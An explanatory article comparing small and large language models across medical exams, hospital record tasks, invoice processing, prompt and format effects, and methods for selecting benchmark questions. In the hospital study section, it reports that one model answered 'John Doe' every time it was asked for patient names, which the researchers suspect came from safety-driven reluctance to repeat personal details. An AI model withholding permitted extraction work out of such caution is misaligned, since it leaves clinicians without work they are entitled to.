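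Nananukul and Kejriwal say that pairing models by developer keeps training roughly constant. That is doubtful for Meta, whose larger model is nine months newer than its smaller one, and for OpenAI, where the difference is 11 months. In four of the study's pairs, both models came out in the same month and have public sizes. One of these pairs uses GPT-OSS 120B, which the researchers added because OpenAI has not disclosed the size of its newer model.

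| Pair | Total parameters | Size ratio | Gap on all four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro | 284 billion and 1.6 trillion | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | 21 and 117 billion | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| MedGemma 4B and 27B | 4 and 27 billion | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Ministral 8B and Mistral Large 3 | 8 and 675 billion | 84 | 10.4 |

The average gap in these pairs is 5.8 points, so a few points of the headline 8.7 probably come from newer training. The DeepSeek tie also suggests that a fivefold difference in size matters little on these exams once the smaller model is large enough.

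### Had the models seen the questions?

All four benchmarks are public, so the models may have been trained on them. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested this by showing each model only the answer choices and asking it to reconstruct the question. The best models could do this for about a quarter of the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B could for 9%. On average, models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others.

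Follow-up checks suggest that the reconstructions didn't come from memorisation, although they look like evidence of it. Two AI raters examined 120 successful reconstructions and judged that the model could have inferred 107 of them from the choices and ordinary textbook knowledge. None reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. In another check, models had to complete a question from its first half. Telling them which benchmark it came from did not, on average, change how closely they matched the real ending.

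Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain much of the gap. The larger model of a pair was also less likely to reconstruct the questions that only it answered correctly, though this evidence is weakened by the possibility that hard questions are harder for any model to reconstruct. A model could also have learned from reworded copies, which neither check would reliably detect.

### Small models in a Swiss hospital

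Every model in the exam study passed MedQA's 60% mark, including Llama 3.1 8B. In *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) tested that model and five others on the records of Lausanne University Hospital. The six models had 8 to 24 billion parameters and ran on the hospital's own server. They received instructions, mostly in French, but no worked examples or search tools.

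*Small LLMs Fail Complex Hospital Tasks in Real-World Trial* (Yesil, 2026) drew wider attention to the study in December. The researchers used stored records and did not use any model in patients' care, so the study wasn't a trial in the medical sense.

Three of the seven tasks have an F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the model's findings that are right) with recall R (the share of the items that it finds):

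F1 = 2PR/(P+R)

The easiest task was to find a dinosaur's colour from two sentences hidden in hospital letters, one saying that the dinosaur was called Jackson and the other that Jackson was purple. Microsoft's Phi-4 found the answer 86.5% of the time and never gave a false one, so its F1 score, the harmonic mean of its precision (1) and recall (0.865), was 0.93.

| Task | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
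| Find the dinosaur's colour | 500 letters | Best F1 0.998 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Find names, dates and other identifiers | 3,687 records | Best F1 0.34 (three models) |
| Find immune-related side effects of cancer treatment | 400 letters | Best F1 0.35 (Phi-4) |
| Translate letters into English | 20 letters | Clinicians satisfied with three models |
| Summarise letters for clinicians | 40 letters | Best word-overlap score 0.169 out of 1 |
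| Rewrite letters for patients | 14 letters | Clinicians dissatisfied with readability and tone |
| Suggest diagnoses and treatments | 10 neurology cases | No model satisfactory on any criterion |

The samples for the last four tasks are small, and word overlap is a crude measure because a good summary can use different words from the reference. But the failures on identifiers and side effects were measured on hundreds or thousands of documents and are too large to be due to chance.

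It is much less clear that size caused them. An older kind of language model, far smaller than any of the six, scored 0.94 on finding identifiers after training on 3,010 of the hospital's own annotated documents. That score seems to give common identifiers more weight. A plain average over the seven types listed is 0.90 for this model and 0.39 for the best of the six. Five of the six models scored zero on names, and one of those five answered "John Doe" every time. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues suspect that safety training had made that model reluctant to repeat personal details, which would be unrelated to its size.

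Within the group of six, the two models with 8 billion parameters came last on both identifiers and side effects. This suggests that size may affect performance on difficult extraction. But Llama 3.1 8B came first on the dinosaur question and on summaries, ahead of a model three times its size.

The researchers tested no large model, so the study can't show how wide the gap between large and small models is at this kind of work. They think large models would do better at summarising, but they also cite research in which about 40% of GPT-4's discharge summaries contained invented details or left out critical ones. The six models tested are also old. None of them reasons at length before answering, and the exam results suggest that a newer model such as Qwen3.5-9B knows far more medicine than Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size.

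### Had the hospital models passed their exams?

At least three of the six models had passed, but narrowly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5%, and a model card on Hugging Face lists MedQA scores of 62.8% for Phi-4 and 69.3% for Meditron3-Phi4, a version of Phi-4 with further medical training. The larger models in the exam study averaged 92.4%. The hospital results therefore show that a narrow pass doesn't qualify a model for clinical work, but leave open how a model scoring 92% would do on the same tasks.

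The two Phi-4 models are the most informative comparison, because the medical version was built from the other. The medical training, which included multiple-choice questions, added 6.5 points on MedQA. At the hospital, the medical version invented information in 11 of 20 translated letters, against two for the original. It also scored lower on side effects, 0.26 against 0.35, and on summaries. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues attribute its poor translations to the extra training, which caused it to cut off its output at about 1,000 tokens. A multiple-choice exam can't detect this fault, because each answer is a single letter.

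In this pair, the model with the higher exam score did worse work. The two models have the same number of parameters, so this result is about training for a test, not about size.

### Invoices, where the most expensive set-up came last

Invoice processing gives a different result. *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, an August 2026 World Economic Forum article by Teo, describes a system of AI agents that investigates errors in supplier invoices and passes the ones it can't resolve to a person. Teo and a co-author at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the system with a company that handles more than $75 billion in invoices a year.

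Four combinations of models processed the same 44 invoices. The premium combination, which paired the strongest reasoning model with an expensive model for reading documents, resolved 91% without human help. A budget combination resolved 95%, and a mid-priced one resolved all 44.

Every failure occurred in detecting duplicate invoices, where the system had to weigh five competing rules to decide whether two invoices matched. According to Teo, the premium model hedged on borderline matches that a simpler model flagged. That is plausible, but hedging isn't always a fault, because asking a person about a possible duplicate takes a few minutes, while paying an invoice twice may cost thousands of dollars. Such caution counts as failure when the score includes only invoices resolved without help.

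The difference is also small. The percentages correspond to 40, 42 and 44 invoices, so the premium combination scored four invoices lower than the best, mid-priced one. If the two were equally good and differed on four invoices, the mid-priced one would win all four about 6% of the time. Teo acknowledges that 44 invoices can't establish a ranking.

The test didn't isolate the effect of model size. The article names no models and gives no parameter counts, and the combinations differed in their document readers as well as their reasoning models. The reader clearly mattered, since the premium reasoning model used about 68% more computation per invoice when paired with a cheaper reader, because it first had to clean up badly extracted text. The test is therefore evidence that a more expensive system can bring no benefit on a narrow, rule-based job, much as the pricier of two OpenAI models had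 almost no advantage on ShellBench.

Stronger models do perform better on other business tasks. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play the Beer Game, a simulation in which each company in a supply chain decides how much to order from the next. Of the four factors they studied (model capability, prompts, guardrails and shared data), capability mattered most, though capability isn't the same as size. A bad order in this game affects other players several rounds later, whereas an error on one invoice usually affects only that invoice.

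### How well do exams predict work?

The gap between large and small models disappears when the small model is already nearly perfect. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.998 on finding a planted fact, so no larger model could beat it by a useful margin. The gap was also close to zero on PubMedQA, where the model judges a short text. It was widest on the MedBullets cases, which require a model to combine medical knowledge with a patient's details. A hospital might therefore expect a large model to help more with diagnosis than with looking up a date in a letter.

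A small model trained for the task can outperform a much larger one. *DxDirector* describes a model with 7 billion parameters that starts from a patient's main complaint and works out what further information it needs. On 1,273 licensing-exam cases rewritten in this form, it scored 50.9%, almost 12 points higher than a medical model with 176 billion parameters. The larger model had no training in this procedure, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of size alone, but it would matter to a hospital choosing between the two.

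There is hardly any evidence comparing the same small and large models on both an exam and a job. Llama 3.1 8B was tested in both medical studies, but the larger Llama 4 Maverick was only in the exam study. The invoice test has no exam scores. Running Ministral 8B and Mistral Large 3 on the Lausanne tasks would be a good start, since they came out in the same month, their sizes are public, and their 10.4-point gap on the exam could be compared with their gap on the tasks. Both are open-weight, so a hospital with enough computing power could run the test without sending records outside.

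## How the prompt and the answer format change the gap

The medical exams and hospital tasks contained different questions, so many things could have changed the gap between models. Two studies from 2026 kept the questions the same and changed only the instructions. In one, requiring an answer format produced a 36-point gap between two models that had scored almost the same. In the other, asking for short answers removed two thirds of a lead that small models held on selected problems. Both effects depend heavily on the test setup.

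### Answers in a fixed structure

Software that uses a language model often needs answers in a format that another program can read. A common one is JSON, which puts each piece of information in a labelled field. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested how such formats affect Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o mini. The sizes of these models are unpublished, so price has to stand in for size.

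One prompt called for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer. Two others required JSON or XML with fields for the known values, the approach, each checked step and the answer. A fourth called for the same content in prose, to separate the effect of the format from that of a longer prompt.

Fan used five benchmarks. MATH-Hard consists of 100 of the hardest MATH problems, and GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems. Two others are sets of logic puzzles, one about putting seven objects in order and the other about tracking seven objects as they swap places. The fifth, MMLU-Pro, has questions with ten answer options, and Fan used those from law, physics and philosophy. The last five columns show the change in points when the models had to use JSON.

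| Model | MATH-Hard, free | MATH-Hard, JSON | MATH-Hard | GSM8K | Ordering | Tracking | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 88.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 52.5 | −36.2 | 0.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | 44.0 | −12.2 | +2.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 | −10.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 34.3 | −28.0 | −4.0 | −8.0 | −24.0 | −19.3 |

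With free reasoning, the two Claude models look equally good at hard mathematics. GPT-4o mini leads the larger OpenAI model by 6.1 points with free reasoning but trails it by 9.7 with JSON, though on 100 problems either lead could be due to chance. XML caused losses similar to those with JSON. The detailed prose prompt lowered Haiku's score by only 8 points, so the length of the instructions explains little of its loss with JSON.

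Fan's explanation is that a model has spare capacity to keep the fields in order while it reasons through an easy problem, but not when the problem is near the limit of its ability. This fits the small changes on GSM8K and the results of a further test, in which the models solved each problem in ordinary text and then converted the solution to JSON. That recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's.

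Most of Haiku's loss, however, came from a limit on response length. Fan limited responses to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON answers hit that limit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku's score rose to 84.0%, 4.7 points below its score with free reasoning. On problems that both models solved, Haiku wrote a median of 665 tokens, compared with 94 for Sonnet. GPT-4o mini never hit the limit and still lost 28 points, so its result is better evidence for the capacity explanation.

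Sonnet's immunity is also uncertain. When Fan later repeated the test with the full JSON structure, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original run. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's servers, because Sonnet's other scores stayed stable. Fan may be right, but if the later scores are correct, Sonnet loses about 30 points too and most of the contrast with Haiku disappears.

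In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave Haiku simpler structures and 8,192 tokens, and it lost nothing. They also tested two pairs of open-weight models with public sizes on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles. Averaged over four formats, Qwen3 lost 5.8 points at 32 billion parameters and 6.6 at 8 billion, while Olmo lost 0.9 points at 32 billion and 3.5 at 7 billion. Requiring a format therefore widened the gap between the large and small models by about one point for Qwen3 and three for Olmo.

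Training seems to matter at least as much. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points, while the newer GPT-5.4 nano gained 2.5. When the open-weight models could reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering, their losses on these tests nearly disappeared. The grading program also made the losses look larger than they were, because it failed to recognize correct answers in unfamiliar notation. When Lee and colleagues had a language model grade the mathematics answers instead, the average loss fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

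### An instruction to be brief

Large models may also lose points by writing too much. A long answer gives a model more chances to make a mistake and then build on it, much as in self-conditioning. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, MD Azizul Hakim tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion by more than five points on average. The large models led by that much on 715 problems.

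Hakim then gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models with different instructions. The brief prompt asked for fewer than 50 words on arithmetic problems and for a letter and one sentence on multiple-choice questions.

| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Small models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 |

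The small models still led overall with the brief prompt. The order reversed on only two of the five benchmarks, which together supplied 24 of the 115 problems. On the 13 GSM8K problems, a 13.1-point lead for the small models became a 7.7-point lead for the large ones, a margin of one problem. On the MMLU science questions, a 27.3-point lead for the small models became a 15.9-point lead for the large ones, but that set has only 11 problems.

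Some evidence suggests that long reasoning caused the errors. The brief prompt cut the large models' median answer from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose by 26 points. Longer answers from large models were also more likely to be wrong. Hakim read 100 of their failures and classified between 41% and 82% of them, depending on the benchmark, as long but faulty reasoning. But difficult problems can cause both long answers and mistakes, so only the change of prompt directly tests whether long reasoning causes errors.

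Besides changing the length, the brief prompt asked for a letter on multiple-choice problems. The standard prompt contained the question and the word "Answer", but no request for a letter. The grading program marked an answer wrong if it found no letter, so a large model that explained the right answer in words could fail with the standard prompt and pass with the brief one. This could affect 68 of the 115 problems.

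The reading-comprehension benchmark, BoolQ, is a useful check because both prompts asked for "Yes" or "No". The small models' lead didn't shrink there, going from 23.5 points to 24.3. Hakim suggests that questions about a passage benefit from longer reasoning. That is possible, but the missing request for a letter elsewhere would produce the same pattern.

### Problems chosen because large models failed

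Choosing problems that large models fail can also make them seem to improve when they haven't. Suppose a small and a large model are equally good, and each has a 70% chance of solving any of 1,000 problems, depending on accidents of wording. The small model will succeed where the large one fails on about 210 problems, so on those it scores 100% and the large model scores 0%. If a tester rewords the prompt in a way that helps neither model, both should solve about 70% of the 210, and the large model will seem to have gained 70 points.

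This effect, called regression to the mean, occurs whenever people select cases by an extreme result that was partly luck and then measure them again. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes the same pattern in results from Llama and Qwen models, in which accuracy mostly rose on questions where it was low at first and mostly fell on questions where it was high.

Chance could easily have affected which problems Hakim selected. The list of models includes only four with at least 70 billion parameters, although Hakim counts 11 in the text. If four is correct, one unlucky answer would lower the group's accuracy on a problem by 25 points, five times the threshold for selection. Hakim also chose the large models for the second test partly because they seemed prone to overthinking, and acknowledges that this makes the measured effect an upper bound.

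The design doesn't control for regression to the mean. Hakim tried the brief prompt only on the 115 selected problems and had no neutral rewording for comparison. Running the standard prompt again wouldn't have helped, because the models always output the most probable token, so they should repeat their original mistakes.

Still, regression probably isn't the whole explanation. In the invented example, the small model falls from 100% to 70%, but the real small models lost only 3.1 points. Either luck contributed little to their high scores, or the brief prompt helped them enough to offset much of the drop.

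A better design would select questions with one set of results and measure the effect with another. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of what changes when companies switch models, came close. It tried 30 questions from each of 11 benchmarks, ten times per model, used the results to choose three benchmarks, and left those results out of the main analysis.

The obvious next step for the brevity study is to run the brief prompt on all 1,485 problems. Even if the prompt did no harm on the other 1,370, a 26-point gain on 7.7% of the problems would raise the large models' overall score by only 2 points. If the prompt lowered their scores on some of the 715 problems where they were ahead, their overall score could fall.

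### Long reasoning in text classification

*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) reports that long reasoning helped large models more than small ones in text classification, which includes tasks such as sorting news by topic and detecting sarcasm. According to the paper's summary, long reasoning raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 by more than 5 points each, but that of Qwen3-8B only from 80.4% to 80.7%. This is the opposite of what one would expect if large models suffer more from long reasoning.

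The figure for the small model seems to be a mistake. In the detailed results, 80.4% is Qwen3-8B's average when it took a majority vote over several shorter chains of reasoning. When it answered directly, its average was 66.4%. Long reasoning therefore added about 14 points, more than it added for any of the five large models. GPT-5.2 gained 1.4 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Max did slightly worse with it.

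The prompt changes the gap within the Qwen family. Qwen3-Max leads Qwen3-8B by 17.6 points when both answer directly and by 2.5 when both reason at length. Most of the small model's gain came from detecting irony and sarcasm, where its direct answers were right 49% and 32% of the time. Those questions had two possible answers, so both scores were below the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen3-8B was the only small model that Guo and colleagues tested with long reasoning, so the result may not apply to others.

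### One prompt for every model, or one for each

Most benchmarks give every model the same prompt, which favours models that happen to work well with it. HELM, a public testing framework from Stanford University, uses simple prompts because its developers want to encourage models that work without "model-specific incantations".

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared HELM's standard prompt with four alternatives. With the standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B led the newer Qwen3 4B by 57.2% to 47.8% across seven benchmarks. When each model used its best prompt, the lead shrank from 9.4 points to 3.8. Asking both models to reason step by step was enough to cut it to 5 points (64.0% to 59.0%). On MMLU-Pro, a 20-point lead became a tie. In this comparison, the large model's advantage was bigger with the standard prompt than with better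 prompts, the reverse of Hakim's finding.

Tuning the prompt for each model can also change how the models rank. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) used software to improve the prompts for five models on eight datasets. Afterwards, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters came first on GSM8K, ahead of one with 123 billion and three closed models. The rankings before and after tuning agreed only weakly. Their average Kendall's tau was 0.23, which means about 62% of pairs of models kept their order if there were no ties. But five models make only ten pairs, and the researchers didn't repeat the tuning to see how much the results varied.

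The effect also appears in newer models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook two other models on chess puzzles after the researchers tuned the prompts.

Changing the prompt is less likely to reorder models whose scores are far apart. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, compared 15 models with three prompts. Models in the middle of the ranking often changed places, but the strong and weak groups stayed apart. The variation in a model's overall score across prompts was typically only 14% of the variation in scores across models.

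Tuning the prompt separately for each model creates a fairness problem, because the result depends on how much work the tester puts into each one. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Giving one model its best prompt and leaving the others with their defaults was enough to change the ranking. A developer can therefore improve its model's rank by tuning the prompt for that model alone.

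Even equal tuning effort may favor some models. Sadjoli and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o to guide all their tuning, and its suggestions may not have suited every model equally well. Testers can reduce the problem by giving each model the same number of attempts, tuning on questions that aren't in the test, and publishing the scores for both the standard and the tuned prompts. Which scores matter more depends on the user. A company that will run one prompt a million times can justify tuning it, but someone who types a new question into a chatbot each time will get results closer to those with the standard prompt.

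## Choosing questions that separate small models from large ones

Many benchmark questions can't separate small models from large ones, because nearly every model gets them right or nearly every model gets them wrong. Several research groups have therefore tried to pick out the questions that can. This can make a test much shorter and more sensitive, but it can also predetermine the result, because the questions are chosen for showing a gap between small and large models.

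### Questions that switch from wrong to right

The Structured Transition Evaluation Method (STEM) sorts questions by the size of model needed to answer them. In *STEM*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, on six benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and GPQA. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

The researchers then ordered each question's eight results from the smallest model to the largest. They recorded a wrong answer as 0 and a right one as 1, so 00011111 means that the three smallest models failed and the other five succeeded. STEM keeps a question with these results because they switch only once, and gives it a transition index of 4, since the fourth model is the smallest that solves it. A question that every model solves has an index of 1, and one that no model solves has an index of 9. STEM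 discards questions with results like 00101101, which switch more than once.

To place an unknown model, a tester gives it the same number of questions from each index and looks for a sharp drop in accuracy. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell by 34 points between index 1 and index 2, which puts it between the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. GLM4-9B's accuracy fell by nearly 20 points between index 2 and index 3, which puts it between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion. Both placements match the models' scores on the full benchmarks.

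Hu and colleagues repeated the test 100 times with samples of 100 questions, and STEM placed both models correctly every time. Random samples of the same size always placed Llama correctly and placed GLM correctly 88 times. But the test covered only two models, and Llama was easy to place because the Qwen3 models on either side of it are 22 points apart.

STEM takes little compute to use once the questions are sorted, but sorting them requires running all eight models on every benchmark. Sorting also requires a modern model family with many sizes, which few developers release, and testers have to repeat it as models improve.

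STEM discarded 66% of the GPQA questions, 42% of MATH and 13% of GSM8K. Hu and colleagues suspect contamination because they think a small model that beats a larger one has probably memorised the answer. Guessing is a simpler explanation for many of the GPQA cases. The questions have four options, and the three smallest models scored only 31–33%. If all eight models guessed every answer, 85% of the questions would fail STEM's rule.

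Small models can also do better than large ones on particular questions. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) trained models of several sizes repeatedly with different random starting points, to separate luck from real differences. Results on single questions were noisy, but even allowing for the noise, the larger models were worse on some. Those models are very old, but the finding gives reason to doubt that a small model's isolated success means it cheated.

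### How much a single question reveals

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, doesn't require a clean switch from wrong to right. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

This is the curve that Epoch AI's index applies to whole benchmarks, with the discrimination a as its slope.

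Suppose a small model has an ability of 0 and a large one has an ability of 1. On a question with a = 2 and b = 0.5, the small model answers correctly with probability 1/(1 + e¹), or 27%, and the large one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. The table compares this question with two less useful ones.

| Question | a | b | Small model | Large model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | 2 | 0.5 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46.2 |
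| Too easy | 2 | −2 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 |
| Badly worded | 0.2 | 0.5 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 5.0 |

The easy question is saturated. The badly worded one has a suitable difficulty, but success on it hardly depends on ability.

In practice, all three quantities have to be estimated from the answers of many models. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, did this for six benchmarks using the results of 102 models. They then built an adaptive test, which updates its estimate of a model's ability after each answer and picks the question with the highest value of

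a² × P × (1 − P)

This quantity, the Fisher information, measures how much a question helps estimate the model's ability. With a = 2, it is 1 when the model has an even chance of answering correctly and only 0.07 when the chance is 98%. The questions therefore get easier for a model that keeps failing and harder for one that keeps succeeding.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, the adaptive test gave steadier results than 50 times as many randomly chosen questions, and it better predicted how models ranked on a related benchmark. A random set of 100 MMLU questions had an average of 0.75 questions with a wrong answer key, compared with 0.01 in the adaptive set.

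Late in the training of OLMo 2 7B, its accuracy on 500 random questions from the HellaSwag benchmark had stopped rising, but its ability as estimated from 500 adaptively chosen HellaSwag questions kept improving until the end. A benchmark can therefore contain evidence of a difference that its ordinary score doesn't show. This comparison was between earlier and later versions of one model, so we can't infer from it how often scores miss differences between small and large models.

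### Shortening a benchmark

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used item response theory to cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100. They grouped questions that were similar in difficulty and in the abilities they required, then kept one from each group. They predicted a model's score on the whole benchmark from its answers to those 100 questions, with an average error of about 2 points.

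An error of 2 points for each model is good enough for a rough comparison but could easily hide a 3-point gap. The short version is also designed to reproduce the full score, so if the full benchmark understates the advantage of large models, the short one will too.

Shortened benchmarks are least accurate for the strongest new models. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Predictions became much worse for models stronger than the ones used to build the short test, and few methods then beat the average score on a random sample. One reason, according to Hofmann and colleagues, is that questions no earlier model solved all receive the same maximum difficulty, so the difficulty scores don't show which of them are harder for a new model that solves some.

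### How the reasoning of larger models differs

In *Where Larger Models Excel*, Lin and Huang (2026) selected questions to find out what large models do better. They compared Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-120B with GPT-OSS-20B, on benchmarks in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. The larger model led by an average of 6.4 points in the Qwen3 pair and 7.4 in the GPT-OSS pair.

The larger GPT-OSS model's lead over the smaller one depended heavily on the benchmark. The lead was 22 points on GPQA's chemistry questions and 14 on problems from the Harvard–MIT tournament. It was less than a point on the mathematics questions in JEEBench, which come from an Indian engineering entrance exam, although both models missed about 16% of them.

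Lin and Huang ran every model ten times on each question and kept the questions on which the larger model's success rate was at least 60 percentage points higher. That left 115 questions for Qwen3 and 106 for GPT-OSS, out of about 2,900. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then read pairs of solutions to the same question, one from each model, and listed two to five reasons why the larger model had succeeded. Lin and Huang grouped the nearly 3,800 reasons by meaning and had GPT-5.2 name each group.

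The most common theme was "constraint-guided reasoning", which means working out which conditions an answer must meet and using them to rule out possibilities, instead of trying candidates one by one.

Suppose, for example, that a model has to find every three-digit number that is divisible by 45 and has three different odd digits. It could try numbers one by one and risk missing some. With constraint-guided reasoning, it would first use the fact that an odd number divisible by 5 ends in 5. The digits must add up to a multiple of 9 because the number is divisible by 9, and their sum must be odd because all three are odd. The sum is therefore 9 or 27, but only 999 has a sum of 27, and its digits repeat. The other two digits must add up to 4, so they are 1 and 3, and the answers are 135 and 315.

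In programming, the larger models were also better at updating a program's variables after every step, a skill similar to keeping a running total.

It's unclear whether these descriptions capture something specific to large models. The prompt told Gemini which solution was right and asked it to explain why. Correct solutions tend to look better organised than wrong ones, whoever wrote them. A good control would show Gemini a right and a wrong solution by the same model. If Gemini gave the same reasons, the descriptions would apply to correct reasoning in general. Lin and Huang also report no control for the length of the reasoning, so a larger model might have found more constraints by writing more.

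### The circularity objection

If a tester keeps questions because large models pass them and small ones fail them, the test is bound to show that large models are better. In STEM, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 33.5% on the full GPQA benchmark and the largest scored 45.1%. On only the questions with a transition index from 2 to 8, the same answers would give them scores of 0% and 100%, widening the gap from about 12 points to 100.

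Repeating runs, as Lin and Huang did, protects against part of this problem. If two models had an even chance on every question, a lead of 60 points over ten runs would occur on only about 17 of 2,900 questions. Lin and Huang found 115 and 106, so luck can't explain most of their selected questions. But two models that are equally good overall can have different strengths, so each would reliably win some questions. A test made only from one model's wins would make that model look better.

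Selecting questions by how hard they are for one model has distorted comparisons. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed questions that were easy for a chosen model, and repeated this with 18 different models. The ranking of models on the remaining questions could change a lot depending on which model was chosen, and human annotators disagreed on an unusually large share of those questions. In smaller experiments with questions that people had written to make a particular model fail, that model's score fell more than the others' did.

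The objection applies less to item response theory, because the calculation doesn't use model size. A question gets a high discrimination if models that do well on the rest of the benchmark tend to answer it correctly. But in a benchmark made mostly of contest mathematics, a question about an unrelated skill would look uninformative, even if large models were much better at it. The method can reveal a difference that easy questions hide, but it is poor at finding an advantage in skills the benchmark hardly covers.

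The best remedy is to choose questions using one family of models and measure the gap between small and large models in another. Lin and Huang's data could support such a test. If the larger GPT-OSS model leads the smaller one by more on the 115 questions chosen with Qwen3 than on the rest, those questions probably reflect an effect of size that isn't specific to Qwen3. Hu and colleagues tested models from outside the Qwen3 family, but only one size of each, so they couldn't check this.

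Researchers who shorten benchmarks already take similar precautions. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) used no results from the test models when choosing questions or estimating their difficulty. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, went further and left out entire model families. Their method still generally predicted those families' scores better than competing methods did, though by a smaller margin. This suggests that questions that are informative for one family are often informative for others, at least for predicting overall scores.

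Testing on another model family doesn't rule out memorisation, because developers train on much of the same public text. If a question has leaked onto the internet, large models from every family may be more likely than small ones to have memorised it. Testers can avoid this by using the selected questions only to learn which kinds of question separate the models, then writing new questions of those kinds for a held-out test. They should also publish the gap on the full benchmark, so readers can see how much the selection changed it.

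### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison needs a small and a large model from the same family and generation. The Qwen3.8 models with 27 billion and 2.4 trillion parameters are good candidates because both are open-weight, so testers can control how they run. One drawback is that Alibaba may have distilled the small model from the large one.

Both models should have the same reasoning budget, measured in either tokens or computation. The larger Qwen3.8 model uses about 3.5 times as many parameters for each token, so if the small model may write 20,000 tokens, the large one could write only about 5,700 with equal computation. Testers should try both kinds of budget. If the large model wins only with equal tokens, its lead may come from extra computation, which matters to anyone paying for that computation.

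The questions should be new and private, and testers shouldn't discard any because of how either model answered. Since the choice of prompt can change scores a lot, testers should choose several prompts beforehand and use all of them with both models. The grading program should accept a correct answer in any reasonable format.

The test should include the same kind of step in tasks of several lengths, such as one, five and twenty steps. If the gap between small and large models on the longer tasks is wider than single-step accuracy predicts, as it was with chained problems, one-step tests don't capture the full difference between the models. The results would also give an estimate of each model's horizon length.

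Before running the test, the testers should state the smallest gap that would matter and promise to publish the measured gap with a 95% interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a check that compares two sets of answers from the same model. If the procedure often finds a difference between them, it is unreliable.

The number of comparisons also matters, because someone who compares two equally good models on 20 benchmarks at the usual 5% significance level should expect one false difference. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public ranking, corrected for multiple comparisons, and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models weren't statistically significant.

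### How many questions it takes

Suppose the small model's true accuracy is 80% and the large model's is 83%. The testers want an 80% chance of detecting this gap, and a 5% chance of finding a difference if there is none. If each model answers its own random sample of questions, the number needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Here n is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1411) / 0.0009, or about 2,600 questions per model.

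GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions. If two models were each tested on a separate sample of that size, a real lead of three percentage points would be statistically significant only about 12% of the time. The benchmark is just large enough to distinguish a score of 80% from a score of 90%.

Giving both models the same questions is much more efficient, because the luck of drawing a hard set affects both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. All that matters is the share of questions, d, that exactly one of the models gets right. If the gap is δ, the number of questions is

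n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

If only the large model is right on 9% of the questions and only the small one on 6%, then d is 15% and n is about 1,300. This value of d is consistent with Wang's rule of thumb about paired comparisons. Separate samples would take 5,200 questions in total, so the testers would need to write only a quarter as many questions and run half as many answers. On a test the size of GPQA-Diamond, the smallest gap they could reliably detect would fall from about ten points to between seven and eight.

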